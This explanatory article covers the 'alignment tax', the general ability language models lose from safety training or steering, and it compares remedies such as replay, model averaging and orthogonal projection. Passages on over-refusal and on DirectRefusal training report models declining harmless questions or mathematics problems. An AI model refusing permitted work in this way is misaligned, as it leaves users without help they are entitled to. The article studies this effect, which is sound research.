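# The alignment tax: how steering a language model's values can cost it general ability, and whether orthogonal subspace methods prevent this

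## What the alignment tax is and how a model's values are changed

The alignment tax is the general ability that a language model loses when its developers change it to follow chosen values, such as harmlessness or honesty. General ability here means performance on tasks that the change was not meant to affect, such as knowledge questions, mathematics, coding and following instructions. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, then find that it solves fewer mathematics problems than before. A value-steering intervention is any change meant to make a model express or obey a chosen value, whatever the technique.

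The simplest measure is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take the score on a general test suite before safety training and subtract the score on the same suite afterwards:

alignment tax = score before − score after

A model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4 points, and one whose score rises from 70 to 71 has a tax of −1. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, instead counts any improvement as a tax of zero.

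Measuring the alignment tax requires choosing which model counts as "before". In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) start from a model they had already trained to follow instructions, so their measure of the tax excludes any ability lost during that earlier training.

The choice of tests matters even more. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how one method of safety fine-tuning changed four small models' scores on five benchmarks. Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, gained 9.14 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. It stayed level on one other test and lost between 1.5 and 2.25 points on each of the remaining three. Its average change is a gain of about 0.7 points across all five tests, but a loss of about 1.4 points without TruthfulQA. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B also go from an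 average gain to an average loss when TruthfulQA is excluded, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows an average gain either way. There is a decent case for excluding TruthfulQA, since it measures something close to honesty, which is one of the values that alignment training aims at.

### From a cost in time to a cost in ability

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the name, and it began as a claim about development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that a careful project to build an aligned advanced AI would take at least 50% longer than a project that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. He assumed that both projects would have the same ideas and similar computing power. He drew comparisons from ordinary engineering, such as the almost bug-free code NASA has written for some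 projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. His argument doesn't require the finished system to be less able.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, used the term "alignment tax" in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019 and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Wiktionary lists the talk as the first recorded use. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion forum, Christiano distinguished two responses. Companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. The entry adds that with no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, aligning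 a system would eliminate all of its performance, so the only choices would be an unaligned AI or none.

That usage covers developers' time and computing costs as well as weaker results. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into performance taxes (the aligned model does worse than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computation, payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one). Only the performance tax fits the narrow sense of lost general capability.

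Reducing one kind of alignment tax can increase another, so a method with a low tax in the narrow sense may have a high one in the broad sense. A common remedy for lost ability is replay, which mixes general training data back in during safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that replay can reduce the losses but uses more computation. It can therefore lower the performance tax while raising the development tax. *SafeSteer* (2026) presents a method meant to keep both low. It needs 100 harmful examples and no general-purpose data, which is less than 1% of the data earlier methods used.

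The narrow sense took hold once researchers had models on which to measure it. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They placed a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, before each test problem, and compared the scores with and without it. Under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they reported that on two tests of Python coding the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The results are encouraging for prompts, but Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce ability.

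In a March 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable. Technical papers now mostly use the phrase to mean lost capability, though definitions of that loss differ. Lin and colleagues use it to mean the forgetting of abilities that a model acquired in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, more cautiously describes it as a family of trade-offs that appear under particular training and testing protocols, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that a loss must occur.

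### Two places to intervene

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by weight matrices, which are grids of learned numbers. An activation is the vector the model computes for a token at a given layer. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text.

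Training changes the weights. It relies on the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast a chosen measure of error would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Training methods differ mainly in where the measure of error comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In preference optimisation, they supply pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the standard version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement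 learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward represents people's judgements, usually through a second model trained to predict them. Developers may apply several of these methods in turn, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one.

Steering edits a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In the basic form, the developer finds a direction associated with some behaviour, such as refusing, and adds a fixed multiple of this "steering vector" to the activations at one or more layers. The developer can turn steering off by no longer adding the vector, whereas undoing training requires a saved copy of the old weights or more training.

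The two kinds of edit also differ in whether the disturbance depends on the input. If training changes a weight matrix W by ΔW, the matrix's output for an input vector x changes by ΔWx, which varies with x and may be zero for some inputs. A fixed steering vector v with strength α shifts the activation by αv whatever the input is. A request for bomb-making instructions and a question about long division therefore get the same shift, unless the developer adds a rule for when to apply it.

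The boundary between the two is not strict. *SafeSteer* uses activation steering to construct a safer "teacher" and then trains the model's weights to imitate that teacher on the tokens that matter for safety. Askell and colleagues did something similar with their prompt, using what they call context distillation. They trained a model to predict text as the original model would with the prompt in front of it, which moved the prompt's effect into the weights.

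### Subspaces and orthogonal projection

Gradients and activations are both vectors, so the same geometry applies to both. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding a given set of directions. On a sheet of paper, for example, the direction (1, 0) generates the subspace of all vectors (a, 0), which is the horizontal line through the origin.

Orthogonal projection splits a vector into a part inside a subspace and a part at right angles to it, and keeps one of the two. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a part along the horizontal line, whose direction is (1, 0). The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for (3, 4) and (1, 0) it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. The horizontal part is therefore 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 4). Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero,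 as it is for (0, 4) and (1, 0).

The projection shortened the vector from length 5 to length 4. How much a projection removes depends on the angle between the vector and the subspace. If the protected direction had been (0.6, 0.8), which points along (3, 4), the inner product would have been 5 and the whole vector would have been inside the subspace, leaving a remainder of (0, 0).

Nothing changes in higher dimensions except the bookkeeping. If the columns of a matrix U are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and together they generate the subspace, then the part of a vector g outside the subspace is

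g − U(Uᵀg)

where Uᵀg lists the inner products of g with each column. A model of 7 billion parameters has a gradient with 7 billion entries, and removing a handful of directions from it takes only a handful of inner products.

Orthogonal methods assume that values and general capability lie in separable directions. If they do, a developer could use a sample of ordinary tasks, known as reference data, to estimate a capability subspace, meaning the directions that seem to carry general ability. The developer would then remove the part of each safety update or steering vector that falls inside that subspace. The remainder should change the model's values without affecting abilities such as mathematics. For this to work, a modest sample has to reveal the directions that matter for a very wide range of abilities, and enough of the value change has to remain after the subtraction. If the value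 change lies entirely inside the capability subspace, the subtraction cancels the intervention. The smaller the angle between the change and the subspace, the larger the share of the change that is lost.

There are reasons to hope that a model's values can be changed without reducing its general ability. *SafeSteer* argues that safety features are sparse in a model's output distribution, so local changes should be enough. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, discusses the related shallow alignment hypothesis, which holds that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds evidence compatible with this in selected models and settings, but says the evidence does not show that reasoning circuits are unchanged in general. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, observe that safety updates can overlap with directions that support existing skills. They regard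 this interference as only one source of the tax. They also list the choice of training data, badly specified objectives, refusal calibration and the sensitivity of benchmarks. Projecting gradients would not directly fix a badly designed benchmark.

### When a lower score is not lost ability

Refusals are the more familiar source of misleading measurements. A model that has learned to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless ones that look similar, a fault known as over-refusal, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer on most benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 70% of a thousand harmless questions right. After safety training, it refuses a hundred of them, roughly at random, and answers the rest as well as before. It now gets 630 right, so the formula gives a tax of 7 points, even though its accuracy on the questions it attempts is still 70%.

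*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting, in which training overwrites knowledge, from the alignment tax, in which the knowledge survives but is harder to draw out. It counts over-refusal and stiff, caveat-heavy prose as part of the alignment tax. Lin and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way, to mean forgetting itself. Both problems make a model less useful, but they need different remedies, and a benchmark score can't show which one a particular model has. The guide suggests aیک practical check: changing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) should partly recover suppressed knowledge but not overwritten knowledge. It also helps to count refusals on harmless questions separately, as Sun, Liu and colleagues do alongside their reasoning tests.

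Changes in answer format are easier to miss. Many benchmarks score answers with a script that looks for a letter or number in a fixed place. If alignment training has taught a model to explain itself in friendly paragraphs, the script may fail to find a correct answer that a human reader would see, and the lower score looks like a decline in reasoning.

Askell and colleagues tested the effect of a prompt containing fourteen example conversations on Lambada, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered scores slightly at all model sizes, which they described as a small tax. But formatting choices changed scores on the same test much more than the prompt did. Whenever they added the prompt, they also recast the test question as a turn in a dialogue between a human and an assistant, so the comparison changed two things at once. A third condition, with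 the dialogue format but without the fourteen conversations, would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the values.

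## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and forgotten skills

Much of the early evidence on the alignment tax comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained from GPT-3 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on answers that contractors had written. They trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank competing answers, then trained the fine-tuned models against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so refusals probably explain little of the results below.

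Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On standard language benchmarks, though, PPO on its own made the 175B model worse:

| Test | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | PPO | PPO with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading), few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
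| DROP (reading), zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense), few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts. The reading and translation scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer, while the HellaSwag score is based on the number of correct choices.

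On zero-shot DROP, the model trained only on demonstrations scored 12 points below GPT-3 before any reinforcement learning. The same model matched GPT-3 when the prompt contained worked examples, which looks more like a change in answering habits than a loss of reading ability. Wordier answers get lower scores on this test even when they are right. That explanation fits less well for PPO without pretraining text, which left the model 7 points below GPT-3 even with worked examples.

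### Mixing the old training back in

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The model's objective, averaged over prompts and texts, was to maximise

reward − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + γ log π(z)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and z is a passage of pretraining text. The β term penalizes Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's answers have drifted from the old model's. The γ term is replay, since it rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text. Setting γ to zero gives the plain PPO model in the table.

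Replay restored SQuADv2 completely and most of the French translation score. A single value of γ, 27.8, worked well from 1.3B to 175B parameters. On the 1.3B model, Ouyang and colleagues also tried to get the same result from the KL penalty alone, but even raising β to 100 times its default value didn't repair the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used for alignment. If few of those prompts involve translation, a model can get much worse at French while the penalty stays small.

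Replay doubled the training time with the amount of pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues chose. It also cancelled some of the intended change in values, at least in the smallest model. On TruthfulQA's standard question format, the 1.3B model answered truthfully 31% of the time as plain GPT-3, 55% after PPO and 30% after PPO with replay. The 175B model kept most of the improvement (28%, 76% and 71%). A low alignment tax on a small model may therefore partly mean that the alignment training had less effect.

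### Catastrophic forgetting

The usual explanation for these losses is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. A language model uses the same weights to translate French and to answer a customer politely, but training on customers' prompts adjusts them only for the second task. If the objective has no term for translation, an update that slightly raises the reward counts as an improvement even if it badly damages translation.

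For a small training step, the effect on another skill depends on the angle between two gradients:

change in error on the other skill ≈ −(step size) × (inner product of the two gradients)

Suppose the alignment gradient is (3, 4), the translation gradient is (−1, 0) and the step size is 0.01. The inner product is −3, so one alignment step raises the translation error by about 0.03. If the translation gradient were (1, 0), the same step would lower the error by the same amount. Alignment training can therefore help some skills while it hurts others. This first-order approximation ignores effects that grow with the square of the step, and thousands of steps can add up to a large change.

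Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe replay and KL penalties as soft constraints. Both discourage forgetting, but neither removes the part of an update that interferes with an old skill. This limitation motivates gradient projection and null-space training, which later sections cover.

### Lin and colleagues' comparison of remedies

Lin and colleagues made the most systematic early comparison of ways to reduce forgetting, in a 2023 study revised in 2024. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, because its pretraining data is public, and they needed that data to test replay. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used the result as their pre-RLHF baseline.

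Lin and colleagues mainly used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to align the model. In each of ten rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They tested three kinds of skill: common-sense and school-exam questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation.

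As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation fell steadily, while performance on common sense rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues plot these results as curves of skill against reward. Curves suit the question better than a pair of scores because almost any remedy can reduce the tax if it also reduces alignment. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each remedy and compared how much skill each one kept at a given reward.

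Early stopping uses the model from an earlier round (the second, fourth, sixth or eighth). Weight penalties increase with the distance between the model's weights and their starting values, measured as either the sum of the absolute changes or the overall length of the change. Knowledge distillation penalises differences between the new and old models' output probabilities. Low-rank adapters restrict the form of the weight change. All of these methods reduced the alignment tax, but they also lowered the reward somewhat.

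Replay beat model averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even when Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. They attribute this to replay covering too little of the pretraining set. The alignment data came to 400 million tokens, so the largest replay sample was about 1.6 billion, or roughly 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the full set (the paper gives 0.03%, which corresponds to 400 million tokens). Some skills may hardly appear in such a sample.

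Among the KL penalties tested for PPO (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), larger ones reduced forgetting only partly, and model averaging again kept more skill for the same reward. This agrees with the InstructGPT result, although the PPO runs were fragile. With penalties below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its best reward. One warning sign was that it suddenly began refusing to answer or leaving sentences unfinished.

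### Averaging the weights before and after

Model averaging needs no extra training data. It takes each weight from the model before reinforcement learning, θ₀, and the matching weight from the model afterwards, θ, and mixes them:

averaged weight = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.70 afterwards, averaging with α = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Early stopping also produces an intermediate model, but that model is on the winding path that training took, while averaging gives a point on the straight line between the old and new models.

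Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method that Lin and colleagues tested. In an appendix, they report that α = 0.2 reduced the tax without any loss of reward, even though it moves the weights 80% of the way back to the model before RLHF.

Their explanation is that the two models can succeed for different reasons. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by the texture of its coat. A model that uses both clues is right more often, because the clues rarely fail together. Lin and colleagues work this out for a simple classifier in which each model relies on n features, n₀ of them shared, and each feature fails with probability p. The benefit of averaging on two similar tasks, compared with two unrelated ones, is

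F(√2(1 − p)n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p)√n)

where F converts its input into an accuracy and always rises with it. With n = 10, p = 0.5 and no shared features, the inputs to F are about 2.24 and 1.58, so averaging helps. If the models share all ten features, both inputs are 1.58 and the benefit disappears.

A one-layer classifier is much simpler than a language model, so the formula is better used to make predictions than as a proof. One useful prediction is that averaging should help most in a model's early layers, because they handle basic features, such as the meanings of words, that both translation and polite conversation need. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26), and averaged one part at a time. Averaging only the input part improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They found the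 same pattern in models they had trained with PPO and with DPO.

This result led to a layer-by-layer version, adaptive model averaging. Each part k of the model gets its own mixing ratio:

weights of part k = (1 − αₖ)θ₀ + αₖθ

The ratios must average to a chosen α, which limits the total change. Within that limit, the method searches for the ratios that give the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues collected about 2,000 high-reward answers from the aligned model and chose the ratios that made those answers most probable. The adaptive version beat uniform averaging for all three training methods and on Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained with DPO.

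Using six or nine parts instead of three allowed more flexibility but made the overall trade-off slightly worse. The reward went up, but reading comprehension fell, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They also tested AdaMerging, an existing method that sets a separate ratio for every layer using labelled examples of the skill to be preserved. When they gave it reading comprehension examples, it did poorly on common sense. Orthogonal methods also rely on reference data, so they run the same risk of preserving the skills in that data but not others.

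The comparison has two limits. The rewards in the main experiments came from a reward model rather than a panel of people, and the baseline excludes losses from instruction tuning, which accounted for most of InstructGPT's drop on zero-shot DROP.

### When alignment training improves a skill

Steering a model can also improve its abilities. Askell and colleagues' conversational prompt, described in the previous section, improved Python coding in their two largest models but harmed it in smaller ones. Training can bring gains too. In the InstructGPT experiments, the 175B model's few-shot score on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, rose from 61.4% to 71.1% after PPO without replay. The test has only 277 questions, so the gain is about 27 more correct answers.

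HellaSwag is weaker evidence for an "alignment bonus", even though InstructGPT scored higher on it than GPT-3. The score fell with PPO alone and rose above GPT-3's only when Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the training. The extra training in predicting text may have caused the gain.

Larger models didn't avoid the tax in InstructGPT's experiments with reinforcement learning without replay, although Askell and colleagues' results could suggest that it disappears as models grow. PPO lowered the 175B model's few-shot SQuADv2 score by 17.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the 1.3B model and 10.0 for the 6B model. The 175B model also lost the most on translation, as larger models had more skill to lose. Gains can also be temporary. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, common sense improved at first and then declined, so a developer who measured only the early rounds would have reported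 an improvement.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

More recent work has moved to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers often call the loss in these models a "safety tax". In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. They mainly tested s1.1-32B, giving it five passes of supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, and compared two datasets.

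Every response in DirectRefusal, a dataset built for the study, has the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Responses in SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about the request before the refusal. The accuracy figures below come from competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

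| Model | Average accuracy | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of harmful prompts. The table also shows forgetting in the opposite direction. Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%, presumably because it included little that would preserve the model's earlier refusals.

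The 31-point loss after training on 1,000 examples may not all be lost mathematical ability. Training repeated a six-word thought thousands of times, and the model could have carried that habit over to mathematics, refusing problems or thinking too briefly to solve them. Huang and colleagues don't report refusals or thought length on the reasoning tests, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, a user of this model would get far fewer correct answers.

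The other two models make the size of the tax seem even less predictable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost 15 points on GPQA with DirectRefusal but only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did less damage because a related DeepSeek model had generated its text, so the examples resembled what the model already wrote. They add that SafeChain also improved safety less in this model, where harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%, than in s1.1-32B. LIMO-32B fits the idea of a trade-off less well, because with SafeChain it lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

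*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says in its definition of the alignment tax that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" reduce general performance. This seems too strong, since a one-point difference on GPQA is only a couple of questions and the loss clearly varies with the data. The survey's claim that existing remedies reduce the tax but still leave a slight loss is better supported.

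The training method may also matter. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they say their findings may not carry over to training like DeepSeek's, which used a second stage of reinforcement learning to align its R1 model. DeepSeek reported that this stage also refined the model's reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches in SAVeR², their November 2026 method. They first fine-tune the model to reason about safety, then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally use reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

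Other remedies change the training examples or restrict which weights can change. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including RealSafe-R1, which collects and filters safety reasoning from an existing reasoning model. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data can give a better trade-off. That finding appears to conflict with DirectRefusal's results, which suggests that length alone isn't the problem. Another method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. This assumes that a developer can find those parameters and that changing the others is enough to make the model safe.

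## Steering vectors and the ability they cost

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't overwrite a skill the way fine-tuning can. But while a steering vector is applied, it changes the activations that every later layer receives, which can make the model worse at tasks unrelated to the chosen value.

### Building and adding the vector

The standard recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of examples that differ in one trait. To steer for honesty, a developer might take several hundred questions and write an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The developer runs both versions through the model, records the activation at the answer in a chosen layer, and averages the differences:

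v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Real activations have thousands of entries, but an example with two shows what the averaging does. Suppose the first question gives activations of (5, 2) with the honest answer and (3, 1) with the dishonest one, and the second question gives (4, 6) and (2, 7). The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), so their average is v = (2, 0). The first entry is 2 higher with the honest answer on both questions, so it stays in the average, while the differences in the second entry have opposite signs and cancel out.

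The developer then adds αv to the activations in that layer. With a strength α of 1.5, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (4, 4). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

The best layer for steering depends on the model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. Activations also differ in size from layer to layer, so the same α can make a small change in one layer and a large change in another. Raj therefore reports a relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation in that layer. In the example above, the added vector (3, 0) has length 3, so if activations in that layer usually have length 10, the relative strength is 0.3.

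### Why a vector for one trait disturbs other work

A fixed vector shifts every token it is added to by the same amount, so in the example above even the tokens of a long division move by (3, 0). If a later layer uses that first entry to track a carried digit, the arithmetic may go wrong. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) gives an example in which a steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote that a prompt gave no price for a pizza, although it did. The paper attributes the error to disturbed attention, which a later section covers.

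The steering vector may also encode concepts other than the intended one. Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair, so if the honest answers are consistently longer or more hesitant than the dishonest ones, the vector will encode length and hesitancy too. Even a vector built from carefully matched pairs may affect other concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be orthogonal, and steering along one also moves the activations slightly along others.

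*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that adding an altruism vector made a model share more money in economic games, so the vector changed the model's decisions as well as its wording. Subtracting the vector didn't reliably make the model selfish, which suggests that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. The model's answers also became less coherent as the steering strength increased.

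Adding a large steering vector can also push activations outside the range that later layers learned to process. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that erased concepts using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. At the median strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the autoencoder. The researchers who ran the experiment attributed the resulting damage to these abnormal lengths.

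Increasing the steering strength can quickly make a model incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests mean-difference vectors on Qwen3.5-27B, which is larger and newer than most models in this literature. All 313 responses passed a coherence threshold at strength 1, but only 63 passed at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong steering can sometimes reduce a model's performance about as much as halving its pretraining compute.

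### Linear gain and quadratic cost

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) work out how behaviour and helpfulness should change with steering strength, r. They measure behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so scores range from −1 to 1, and helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. They conclude that, for small r, behaviour improves in proportion to r while helpfulness falls in proportion to r².

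Their argument has three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to the strength of steering. This is a first-order assumption, so it should fail for large vectors.
- On questions where the value matters, the change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, and raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
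- On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to the answers, so it is as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one.

The first two assumptions give a lower limit on behaviour:

behaviour ≥ tanh(cr + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the behaviour score without steering, and c combines the margin with the sensitivity of the final layer. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Its inverse, arctanh, makes the curve start at B₀. A model that starts very close to −1 is on the flat part of the curve, so steering changes its behaviour little at first but already reduces its general ability.

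The first and third assumptions give an upper limit on helpfulness, where P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering:

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + k²r²/2))

The constant k sets how fast the noise grows, and a, which is at most 1, sets how loose the limit is.

The squared term comes from how a model turns scores into probabilities. It weights each answer by the exponential of its score, then divides by the total. Suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers, and steering raises one's score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. The first answer's weight rises by 10.5% and the second's falls by 9.5%. The linear parts cancel, but the combined weight of the wrong answers still rises slightly, which lowers the probability of the right one. Doubling the shift to 0.2 changes the weights by +22.1% and −18.1%, which makes the net gain four times as large.

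The table below applies this to a model that gives the correct answer half the time and each of the two wrong answers a quarter of the time. One wrong answer's score rises by 0.1 for each unit of steering strength, and the other's falls by the same amount. The behaviour score starts at 0, and c is 0.1.

| Strength | Gain in behaviour score | Loss in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
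| 1 | 0.100 | 0.12 points |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.50 points |
| 4 | 0.380 | 1.95 points |
| 8 | 0.664 | 7.22 points |

Each of the first two doublings of steering strength roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss of general ability. Going from strength 1 to strength 8 multiplies the gain by less than 7 and the loss by almost 58. If the result holds, steering is worth the lost ability only at low strengths.

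The linear parts cancel exactly here because the example is symmetrical. On a real question they usually won't, so a small push may help or hurt in proportion to its size. Over many questions, these random effects should average out, leaving the quadratic loss on questions that the model usually gets right. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third assumption. If a vector for caution consistently pushed the model towards answers such as "none of the above", the loss would start out linear.

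The upper limit on helpfulness can also be loose. With a = 0.25, a question that the model gets right half the time has a limit of 80% at zero strength, so accuracy could rise before falling without contradicting the theorem. The evidence for a peak near zero comes from the experiments.

For those experiments, Wolf and colleagues used 128 pairs of statements for each behaviour. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most, instead of taking a simple mean. They steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered its chat version in the opposite direction. They then applied the same vectors while the models answered questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science.

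Behaviour followed the S-shaped curve, and helpfulness fell along a roughly parabolic one. At a steering strength of 2.5, every behaviour had changed from negative to positive, while the loss of helpfulness was still modest. At high strengths, accuracy approached 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The knowledge tests were repeated on Llama 3.1 8B, and the Llama 2 chat model was tested on coding problems, where performance again peaked near zero strength.

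The curves match the theory better in shape than in their constants. Wolf and colleagues fitted the curves by adjusting these constants, which came out between 0.5 and 3 for behaviour and between 0.33 and 0.66 for helpfulness. Direct measurement of the final layer gave 0.1 to 0.4 for both. They attribute the gap for behaviour to measuring over the whole range of steering strengths, when most of the change happened in a narrow part of it.

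Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the standard mean-difference vector moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Steering only along the "sharp" directions, where the response curves most steeply, reversed the intended behaviour 53% to 100% of the time. Removing the vector's component along these directions typically shortened the vector by less than 3% but reduced the curvature by a median factor of four, so a small part of a vector can cause much of the nonlinearity.

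### Steering compared with a written prompt

A developer can also change a model's behavior by prompting it. Prompting needs no access to activations, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether steering is worth the loss of ability.

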